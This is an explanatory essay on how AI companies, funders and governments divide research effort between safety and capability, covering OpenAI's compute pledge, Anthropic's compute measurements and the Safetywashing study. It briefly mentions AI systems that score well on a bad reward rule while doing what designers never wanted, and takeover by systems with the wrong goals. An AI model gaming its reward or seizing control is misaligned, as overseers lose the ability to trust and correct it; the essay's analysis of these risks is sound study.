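# Dividing AI research effort between preventing catastrophe and advancing capability

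## The choice between preventing catastrophe and advancing capability

Most research on artificial intelligence (AI) aims to make AI systems more capable, while a much smaller part aims to keep them from doing serious harm. The same people, money and machines can serve either purpose, so anyone who controls some of them has to divide them, if only by default. Compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, is needed to train new models, run experiments and serve paying customers, and a chip busy with one of these jobs is unavailable for the others.

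Researchers, grantmakers, companies and governments all divide AI research effort, but they control very different amounts of it. A single researcher chooses only what to work on, and 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* advises asking where an extra year of work would have the greatest effect. A grantmaker divides a budget between fields, a choice that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, describes in *Cause Selection* as the most important one a philanthropist makes. A frontier company, one of the few that build the most capable AI systems, splits its staff and chips between teams. A government can fund either kind of work and can also make rules that change everyone else's split. In 2024 a US commission advised Congress to fund a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the best humans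 at every kind of thinking.

Capability research is work meant to make AI systems do more, or do it faster or more cheaply, such as finding a way to train the same model on half as many chips. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of control. An example is work on stopping a chatbot from explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen, even when the user disguises the request.

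Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a severe pandemic or worse, up to human extinction. One example is the release of a virus engineered with an AI system's help. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set a higher threshold of 100 million deaths or something morally comparable, which Covid-19 did not reach. The AI catastrophes they list include a takeover by systems with the wrong goals and a war in which one state attacks another to stop it from building AGI first. Better training methods might prevent the takeover but would do little to prevent the war, so technical safety research addresses only part of the risk.

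### The whole split and the next unit

Arguments about the balance often confuse two questions: what share of all effort safety and capability research should each get, and where the next dollar, researcher or chip would do the most good, given how resources are currently divided. A person can believe that capability research should get nine-tenths of the total, because it may bring medicines and economic growth, and still want the next million dollars to go to safety, because safety currently gets far less than a tenth.

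An individual researcher and a large company face different questions, because one researcher's year of work barely changes the total effort going to preventing catastrophe or advancing capability, while a large company's choices can change both totals. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* makes this distinction in its discussion of coordination. An individual looks for the most pressing problem at the margin, while a large group has to work out how its people should ideally be distributed across problems and which way to shift them.

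The usual tool for the marginal question is a framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving created it, and 80,000 Hours later gave it a quantitative form, as a product of three terms:

- Importance: the good done for each per cent of the problem solved.
- Tractability: the per cent of the problem solved for each per cent added to the resources working on it.
- Neglectedness: the per cent added to those resources by one extra dollar or person.

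Multiplying the terms cancels the intermediate units, leaving the good done per extra dollar. On this definition, neglectedness depends only on the size of the field, because a dollar is a bigger proportion of a small budget than of a large one.

Proportions matter because returns diminish as people take the best opportunities first. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, argued that progress in a field made up of many different problems grows with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling of resources adds about the same amount of progress. Drug development fits this pattern. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year stayed roughly level while spending on finding them grew exponentially, although other causes may have contributed.

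### Ten million dollars in two fields

Suppose that safety research receives $200 million a year and capability research $100 billion. (These are round numbers for the arithmetic; actual spending is harder to pin down.) Under logarithmic returns, a field with resources R produces k × ln(R) plus a constant, where k measures how valuable a given proportional increase is in that field. A donor adds $10 million:

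- In safety research the gain is k × ln(210/200), or about 0.0488k.
- In capability research it is k × ln(100.01/100), or about 0.0001k.

If k were the same in both fields, the money would do about 490 times as much good in safety research. For the donor to be indifferent, doubling capability research would have to be worth about 490 times as much as doubling safety research.

Under the same curve, the best way to divide a fixed sum is in proportion to the two values of k. Someone who thinks doubling capability research is worth nine times as much as doubling safety research should want a tenth of the money to go to safety. In the example, safety gets about 0.2 per cent.

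The factor of 490 doesn't settle the question, because it comes entirely from the size of the two fields, and the dispute is over the values of k. Safety research may be neglected because nobody knows how to do much of it well, in which case its k is small. 80,000 Hours gives the parallel of ageing, an enormous problem whose causes few people work on, partly because many scientists think it is too hard. People disagree even about the sign of k for capability research, which is positive if faster progress mainly cures diseases and negative if it mainly brings dangerous systems closer. It could be positive even for someone who cares only about catastrophe, since in some models faster progress lowers the total risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe one reason its supporters give, which is that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to use as research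 assistants.

The curve may be wrong. Cotton-Barratt expects it to fail at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher, and near the end, where they may be lower. Some problems don't have diminishing returns at all. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of clearing a pile of rubbish from a back garden. Each dollar removes about as much rubbish as the last, so neglectedness doesn't affect the calculation.

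Other problems are all-or-nothing, and parts of alignment (getting AI systems to act as their designers or users intend) may be among them. For such problems, *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns against treating the difficulty as known. Suppose a donor is certain that a solution costs $205 million, and $200 million has already been spent. The next $10 million then seems certain to solve the problem. If the cost could instead lie anywhere between $100 million and $100 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, going from $200 million to $210 million covers only about 0.7 per cent of the possibilities. That may still be an excellent use of $10 million, but it is much less likely to solve the problem than the donor thought.

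These estimates can also miscount spending. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to rough estimates of this kind, describes people who measure the importance of a broad problem but count only the spending on a narrow version of it. Comparing the whole danger from AI with the budgets of a few specialist charities makes this mistake, because it leaves out other spending, such as what AI companies spend on securing their own products. 80,000 Hours' scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, but the organization doesn't believe the true differences are that large. The factor of 490 should not be taken at face value either. It justifies looking closely at the small field before adding to the large one, but it doesn't reliably measure how much better the small field is.

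### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the order in which technologies are developed, rather than how to divide one budget between two kinds of research. He started from the view that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban that is sometimes broken is good enough for some dangers, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach might end humanity if it released a self-replicating machine that could consume the natural environment. He thought people could still influence how fast different technologies develop and, to some extent, which comes first.

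He called the resulting policy differential technological development. It would slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostic tests while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, defences should be in place before many independent powers can attack. An advance that helps attackers and defenders equally counts as neutral unless it comes from a trusted country.

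The idea does not by itself favour slower AI. Bostrom wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to come early. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that superintelligence could then help with other dangers, for instance by shortening the gap between dangerous nanotechnology and the defences against it. Nanotechnology, if it came first, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

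Some protective work can go ahead without a decision about how fast AI should advance. *AI Could Break Things*, an essay on AI policy, recommends cleaner indoor air, vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses, and monitoring of wastewater for new viruses. These measures would reduce the harm from an AI-designed pandemic, and they would be worth having even if AI never contributed to one. The essay concedes that no such ready measure exists for loss of control over a superintelligent system. Most of the argument over the balance is about that risk.

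### Spillover, and the case of human feedback

Differential development works only where the protective technology can be separated from the dangerous one, as a vaccine can be from a virus. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably is harder to classify, because it makes the system both safer and more useful. Spillover is the amount by which safety research also advances capability, or capability research also advances safety.

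Training from human feedback is the best-known case of research motivated by both safety and capability. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train AI systems on tasks for which nobody could write a good scoring rule. A system that maximises a bad rule can score well while doing something its designers never wanted. In their introduction, they linked their work to worries about such misalignment and also pointed out that solving the problem could extend the reach of machine learning.

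In this method, a person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, scores each clip and adjusts its scores to match the person's choices. If the scores are a and b, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). The system then trains to earn high scores from the reward model, which can score far more behaviour than a person could. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

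OpenAI later applied the technique to GPT-3, a language model (a system that learns to predict text). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors write sample answers and rank the model's outputs. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have used only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It was also better at following bad instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

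Training the largest version on feedback took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' uses, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. A company could have made the same argument on purely commercial grounds. In November 2022 OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT, trained with the same methods and slightly different data. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

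*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's 2023 defence of work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), prompted a dispute in its comments about how much this work had sped up AI. One critic guessed that ChatGPT alone had the effect of $10 billion in extra investment in capability research, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback. Christiano thought that the free chat interface mattered more and that simpler training on good sample dialogues would have worked nearly as well. The critic replied that Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which seemed to lack feedback training, behaved erratically, but this account of its training was a guess. Their views on the amount of extra investment were fairly close. Christiano was willing to accept $10 billion if total AI investment was $200 billion to $500 billion, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would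 have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the harm was greater because this money went more directly towards AGI than most AI investment did.

These estimates are guesses by two well-informed people, but they show how spillover can affect a comparison of the two fields. Christiano argued that safety researchers should normally contribute little to capability because they are few and do not aim to speed it up. The example supports this. Even if each safety dollar advanced capability as much as ten dollars spent on it directly, $10 million would add 5 per cent to safety research and only 0.1 per cent to capability research. But a single commercial success on the scale the critic had in mind would add 10 per cent to capability research, so the average project and the rare success need separate treatment.

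In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether tests of AI safety also measure general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score based on a dozen tests, then checked how closely each safety test correlated with that score. Among common measures of how well a model satisfies human preferences, the correlation was 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench and 62.1 per cent for Chatbot Arena. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. A company can therefore raise its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues propose reserving the term "safety research" for goals that can be measured separately from general capability.

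The correlations show that greater capability raises these scores, but not how much work on the scores raises capability. They are therefore more useful for judging what deserves credit for a higher score than for judging what that work causes. The overlap isn't universal either, since some methods have made models much harder to attack without making them more capable in general.

### Three questions for any case

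Whenever the balance between safety and capability shifts, or fails to, the same questions help to explain it.

Evidence of danger might have shifted the balance between preventing catastrophe and advancing capability, but so might a new law, a rival's product, a donor's change of mind or a fall in costs. Training on human feedback spread both because it protected users and because it helped sell products. Only the first reason would favor adopting an unprofitable safety method.

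**Did a past shock influence the choice?** Many people expect effort to shift towards prevention after a warning shot, a harmful but limited event that shows a larger danger is real. Acting before such an event is less necessary if shocks reliably cause that shift, and more valuable if the attention fades or goes only to preventing an exact repeat.

**Would capability progress have happened anyway?** Cotton-Barratt notes that research left undone today is likely to get done later, so the value of doing it now is mostly the value of having it sooner. One of Christiano's commenters argued along these lines that if others would soon have developed human feedback anyway, his work on it did neither harm nor good. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot. That applies to harm as well as good, so the thing to estimate is how much sooner a safety method arrives, or how long a capability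 advance is delayed when somebody holds it back.

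## How much AI companies devote to safety research

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their resources between safety and capability, so the debate relies on a few figures. In 2023, OpenAI promised safety 20 per cent of a pool of compute. In 2024, a group of prominent scientists called for a third of research budgets. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that safety used 6 per cent of its research compute. These are percentages of different things, and converting them to a common base changes their ranking. In 2025, for example, OpenAI could have fully kept its promise while using a smaller share of its chips for safety than Anthropic reported.

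### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team for aligning superintelligence, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 human-feedback method. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years and promised the work 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured to date. The team needed a lot of compute because it planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a very large scale.

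Sutskever and Leike justified the pledge with a forecast rather than a past accident. They argued that superintelligence might arrive within the decade, and that training on human feedback would stop working once people could no longer judge what the systems were doing.

The words "secured to date" matter because OpenAI's compute was growing fast. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, measured its computing capacity by electricity use: 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 per cent of capacity in 2025. The true share would be higher if OpenAI was counting chips it had ordered but not yet received. It would be lower once adjusted for newer chips, which do more computing per watt. If the fifth was instead a total to use up over four years, it averages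 5 per cent of 2023 capacity each year, or about 0.5 per cent of capacity in 2025.

The team lasted ten months. It published a study in which a much weaker model supervised GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI also set aside $10 million for grants to outside researchers. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products.

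*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), by Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune*, draws on interviews with about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that it never came close to receiving 20 per cent. Leike was one party to a dispute and Kahn's sources were anonymous, so their accounts fall short of an audit. But when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied to Leike in public, they defended the company's safety record without giving any figures for compute.

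In August 2024 Altman restated the promise as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company, which has been OpenAI's stated position since the team closed. This promise is much bigger than the original because it is no longer limited to the computing resources OpenAI had as of 2023. It is also much easier to meet, since the resources no longer have to go to aligning superintelligence and "safety efforts" could include filtering abusive messages in ChatGPT or training it to refuse dangerous requests.

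According to Leike, work on products took effort away from safety. OpenAI's pledge had little protection from that pressure because it included no schedule, published accounts or outside check. The pledge's original four-year period runs until July 2027.

### The demand for a third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* days after the team closed, called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets into safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had done much of the early work on the neural networks that modern AI systems use, wrote it with some two dozen colleagues. The paper also called for breakthroughs on several problems, including how to check work that people can't easily judge, how to find out why a system acts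 as it does, and how to test for dangerous abilities.

They did not calculate the figure of a third from an estimate of returns. On the logarithmic curve from the previous section, a third is the right share for someone who thinks that doubling capability research is worth twice as much as doubling safety research. A fifth is right if doubling capability research is worth four times as much, and 6 per cent if it is worth about 16 times as much.

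A company and the public could agree about every technical question and still want different shares of research to go to safety. The company keeps much of the profit from capability research, while everyone bears the risk of a catastrophe, so the company will tend to choose a smaller safety share than a public body would. This is a reason to demand a certain share from companies rather than leave the choice to them.

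Going from 6 per cent to a third would multiply safety research more than fivefold, even if the total stayed the same. The main practical objection is that there may not be enough trained people or good ideas to expand that quickly. Some of the new budget might go to weak projects, or to existing projects under a new name. This is a stronger argument for raising the share gradually and monitoring how the money is spent than for staying at 6 per cent, since a field that expects more money can train people in advance.

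### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic released its figures in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), and how the company allocates compute. Compute allocation shows where a developer puts its effort. Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest research inputs to verify, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

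EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week from 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven R&D took about 12 per cent. Safety work is defined by its purpose and AI-driven R&D by who does it, so an AI agent running a safety experiment could in principle count towards both. Subtracting the two figures from 100 therefore doesn't give the share for human-led capability research.

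To produce such a figure, somebody has to label the jobs running on the company's chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could do this to support pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. The company would log each job's chip-hours and, for research jobs, the person responsible and the code and data involved. It would convert different kinds of chip into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. It would also estimate how much compute sat idle.

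It is difficult to measure how much research goes to safety, mostly because jobs are hard to classify. Suppose a team trains a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, which makes the model both safer and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen would count that job as capability research, as they do any work that improves capability. A company that classified jobs by their main purpose might count it as safety research. The two methods could produce quite different percentages for the same week of jobs.

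Anthropic qualified its 6 per cent figure by saying that safety work needs less compute than training does. This is plausible, because training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for months, while a researcher studying why a model lied in one conversation may need only a few. If so, safety could have a much larger share of Anthropic's researchers than of its chips, and the figure would understate the effort.

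Even with this caveat, safety researchers may have less compute than they could use. Leike complained in 2024 that his team had too little. The argument also weakens as AI systems take over research, because running those systems takes compute. If AI systems eventually do most research, a field's share of compute will come close to its share of the labour.

The choice of week could matter too. If safety teams use a steady 6 units of compute and all research uses 100, their share is 6 per cent. In a week when a big training run raises the total to 150, it falls to 4 per cent, although the safety teams are using as much compute as before. Measurements taken over a year would be much more informative than those from one week. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if the leading companies agree to slow down. It plans to have independent evaluators from several organizations work inside the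 company and monitor measures like these, which would also address the problem that it currently assesses itself.

### Chips, salaries and forgone sales

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked for a third of budgets, which include salaries, so 6 per cent of compute doesn't by itself show that Anthropic falls short. Estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, allow a rough check. They put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $2.9 billion for everything else, including staff.

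If all of the $2.9 billion were research spending, the research budget would be $7 billion, and a third of that would be about $2.33 billion. The real research budget is smaller, because the $2.9 billion includes sales staff and offices. Safety's 6 per cent of research compute comes to about $0.25 billion, so safety would need another $2.08 billion, or about 72 per cent of the $2.9 billion, to reach a third. If only half of the $2.9 billion was research spending, safety would fall short of a third even if it received all of that half. The calculation applies a share from July 2026 to spending from 2025, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Anthropic is well short of a third, unless its definition of safety leaves out a lot of work that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues would include, such as work on ethical use.

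Some of what a company gives up for safety doesn't appear in its budget. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for several things, including its heavy spending on compute to accelerate AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply. He regarded this spending as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and argued that the company's costly safety decisions over the past year far outweighed Calvin's list. His examples included delaying the release of a model called Mythos and adopting strict safeguards against biological misuse, which also block some paying customers' legitimate requests.

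He has a point about measurement, because holding back a finished model for a month might cost more in lost sales than a month of safety research does, yet add nothing to safety's share of compute. But a delay protects people only from that model, while research can also make later models safer. Amodei's wider defence is that a company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices when it is at the frontier. This reasoning can justify almost any amount of capability spending, so it needs evidence that rivals do follow. He could point to his company's part in passing SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, because a law binds rivals even if they wouldn't follow the company's example voluntarily.

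### From research compute to all compute

OpenAI promised a share of its total compute, while Anthropic's 6 per cent is a share of its research compute only. The two figures can't be compared without knowing what share of Anthropic's total compute goes to research.

Anthropic's filing with US regulators, which it made public in October 2026 before a planned sale of shares, gives partial evidence of how much the company devotes to safety research. At least 62 per cent of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73 per cent in early 2026, went to uses other than serving paying customers. Most of this probably went to research and training, though the category could also include free users and the company's own everyday use of its models.

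Epoch AI had estimated a similar figure for 2025 from press reports. Anthropic reportedly expected to lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion, and reportedly spent $4.1 billion of this on training. Its reported gross margin was 40 per cent, so serving customers cost the other 60 per cent of revenue, or $2.7 billion. The resulting research share is 60 per cent, close to the filing's 62, though Epoch AI calls the Anthropic estimate somewhat speculative. Its figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they published when they sold shares in January 2026. The OpenAI figures come from a separate Epoch AI analysis, *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*.

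| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 71% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

All four companies spent more compute on research than on serving users. "Research" here includes training the models they later sold, although Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than the final training of released models.

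Multiplying Anthropic's 6 per cent by 73 per cent gives 4.4 per cent of all compute, and using Epoch AI's 60 per cent instead gives 3.6 per cent. About 4 per cent is a reasonable round figure. It assumes that the week in July was typical, that nearly everything that didn't serve paying customers was research, and that a dollar buys about the same amount of computing in each use. It also assumes that no safety work happens outside R&D, which is probably wrong.

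While serving customers, AI companies also run classifiers, which are smaller models that monitor conversations for attempts at misuse. In Dean and Larsen's invented example of what a company might disclose, capability research takes 64 per cent of compute, serving customers 21 per cent, idle chips 7 per cent, classifiers 4 per cent and non-capability research 4 per cent. Non-capability research is then about 6 per cent of research compute, which happens to match Anthropic's figure. Counting classifiers as safety would double safety's share of total compute from 4 to 8 per cent. Whether to count them depends on the question, because they make today's products safer but contribute little to the problem that OpenAI's team set out to solve.

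Anthropic's safety research took roughly 4 per cent of its compute in mid-2026, while the narrow reading of OpenAI's promise would have required about 2 per cent in 2025. The version Altman gave in 2024, 20 per cent of all the company's compute, would be about five times Anthropic's share, or two and a half times if Anthropic's classifiers took as much compute as those in the invented example.

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If that is the company's whole compute bill, the 4.4 per cent share for safety comes to roughly $390 million in six months. The previous section's example assumed $200 million a year for all safety research, so the field is a good deal larger than that, at least if what Anthropic labels as safety counts.

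If doubling safety research and doubling capability research were equally valuable, an extra dollar inside Anthropic would do about 16 times as much good in safety, because capability research has about 16 times the compute. That is still a large advantage, but it is much smaller than the factor of 490 in the earlier example. A donor could reasonably believe that one particular kind of capability research is 16 times as valuable as safety research, but would need much more confidence to believe it is 490 times as valuable.

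Anthropic's compute is going to grow a great deal. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. If safety research kept its 4 per cent share, it would receive $32 billion of that over the life of the contracts. But capability research would grow in the same proportion, so both would gain the same number of doublings, and under logarithmic returns each doubling adds the same amount. Whether this counts as progress depends on whether safety has to keep up with capability or only reach some fixed level of understanding.

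Those commitments may also make the split harder to change. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic has to pay for the chips even if its customers leave. A company in that position will want to earn money from its chips, by serving customers now or by building a better model to sell next year, and safety research does neither directly. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. If so, the 12 per cent for AI-driven research is likely to rise. Raising the 6 per cent as well would mean taking compute from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models that choice.

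### Counting publications

Most companies have released nothing like Anthropic's measurement, so people have looked for public signs of effort, of which publications are the easiest to count. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from the index of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Finke used a language model to estimate, from the title alone, the probability that each item was about safety, capability or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, then estimated how each company's safety share had changed over time.

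OpenAI's share was rising, Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was clearly falling. This surprised Finke because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. He concluded that the reputation mostly dates from around 2023, but warned that the count may have little to do with how the companies divide their effort.

There are good reasons for that warning. One reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not counted. That would lower Anthropic's share, and could make it appear to fall over time if more of the work moved there. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research in fields such as biology that has nothing to do with its chatbots, which inflates its total and so lowers its share too. A short blog post also counts as much as a two-year project. Finally, the method rounds each title's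 probability of being about safety to zero or one, so if every title had a 40 per cent chance, it would find no safety research at all.

The most serious objection came from a reader who thought no public data could answer the question. Frontier companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because their rivals would use it, whereas they gain little by keeping most safety research secret. A company that devoted 95 per cent of its effort to capability and published only the other 5 per cent would appear to work only on safety. Finke had expected successful capability results to appear after about six months, but the reader replied that most never do. If OpenAI published less of its capability research each year, its safety share would rise in Finke's data even if it still divided its effort the same way.

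Counts of all AI papers avoid the problem of company secrecy, because most of these papers come from universities. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues cited an estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory used software to sort papers by topic for *The state of global AI safety research* (2024). It found that about 2 per cent of AI papers between 2017 and 2022 were about safety, although the annual number of safety papers roughly quadrupled over that period.

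These figures describe an academic field, so they are weak evidence of how a frontier company divides its chips. The total includes thousands of papers that apply existing AI methods to medical scans, crops or traffic, and hardly any of those bring more dangerous systems closer. Leaving them out would raise the safety share. The safety category usually includes work on fairness and the reliability of ordinary software as well as catastrophic risk. Counting only the papers on catastrophic risk would lower the share, and nobody knows which correction would be larger.

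One reader of Finke's analysis argued that the share a company devotes to safety makes no difference, because none of the companies does safety work that could prevent human extinction, and that the safety teams mostly make it harder to persuade governments to shut the companies down. Few people who study the subject would go that far. But every measure so far is of what goes into safety research, and a company could double its share without making its systems any safer.

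### Why the labels mislead

All of these figures depend on someone's judgment of what counts as safety, and that judgment can be badly wrong. *Safetywashing*, a study by Ren and colleagues, gives the most systematic evidence on this question. It found that some common safety tests largely measure general capability.

Ren and colleagues started with models' scores on capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted average of these scores that captured as much of the variation between models as possible. This average accounted for about three-quarters of the variation, so a model that was good at one kind of task was usually good at the others. They used it as each model's capability score when calculating correlations with safety tests. A correlation near 100 per cent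 means that the safety test ranks models almost exactly as general capability does. A correlation near zero means that the test measures something else, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on it.

The results varied a great deal between areas of safety research:

- TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, had a correlation of about 80 per cent. Models that know more avoid more of these mistakes, whether or not anyone has tried to make them honest.
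- Tests of whether a model can recognise wrong behaviour also followed capability closely, because recognising what people consider wrong is partly a matter of understanding the text.
- Resistance to jailbreaks, which are messages written to trick a model into breaking its rules, had little to do with capability.
- On tests of whether a model lacks knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse.

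Two measures of calibration differed sharply in how closely they correlated with capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims 70 per cent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, rewards both calibration and accuracy, and it correlated almost perfectly with capability. A measure of calibration error alone correlated only weakly. A company could therefore report steady progress on calibration just by training larger models and choosing the Brier score.

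A high correlation suggests that the property will probably improve anyway as companies pursue capability, so an extra safety researcher may add less there than in an area that scale doesn't affect. The property may still be important, since people are better off with a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the cause. A low correlation isn't enough to make a test worthwhile, because a test that gave random scores would also have a correlation of about zero.

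The same problem affects company budgets, although the study compared tests. A company with 100 units of research compute might use 6 for work that only improves safety, 14 for work that improves both safety and capability, such as training on human feedback, and 80 for work that only improves capability. It devotes 6 per cent to safety if it counts only the first category, and 20 per cent if it also counts the second. It could therefore meet a 20 per cent target by changing what it counts, without changing its research. For the same reason, nobody can tell how far apart Anthropic's 6 per cent and Altman's 20 per cent are without knowing how each company counts the mixed work.

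Since the study appeared, proposals to limit capability research have made the definition more urgent, because a company under a limit would have a strong reason to relabel its capability research as safety research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) don't think any definition can track exactly what improves capability, because the boundary is too fuzzy. They look for a rule that would still slow progress if companies tried to get around it, and that experts would mostly apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet both requirements, but it would give the company no reason to move compute into safety research. Their rule allows some exceptions and otherwise errs toward counting too much as capability research.

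Counting doubtful projects as capability research works better for limiting that research than for measuring a company's safety effort. If a regulator wrongly classes a safety project as capability research, the company loses some compute for safety, but the opposite mistake lets dangerous research continue labelled as safety work. Someone who only wants to measure the company's effort has no such reason to favor one classification. The same data could reasonably yield one figure for a regulator and a higher one for a report on the company's efforts, provided that each figure came with the rule used to classify projects.

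Dean and Larsen believe strong auditing could keep the error in a company's disclosure to around 6 per cent, even if the company was trying to cheat. If they mean 6 per cent of all compute, the error would be much smaller than the 64 per cent for capability research in their invented example, but larger than the 4 per cent for non-capability research. An audit that accurate could show whether a company had halved its capability research, but not whether it had doubled its safety research or done none.

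For the smaller category they suggest a different check, where each company would publish descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute labelled non-capability went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 per cent of the time. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's own description.

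## How philanthropic and public funders choose what to support

Philanthropic spending on AI safety is easier to follow than company spending, because the money goes to outside organizations and the funder usually names them. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes Coefficient Giving as the largest funder in the field and discloses that Coefficient is also 80,000 Hours' main funder. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

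### Coefficient Giving's budget

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the sums it committed in each field:

| Field | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected for the year |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by about September |

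Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people for the field. Coefficient also funds AI policy work, which the first row doesn't list, so its total AI funding may be higher.

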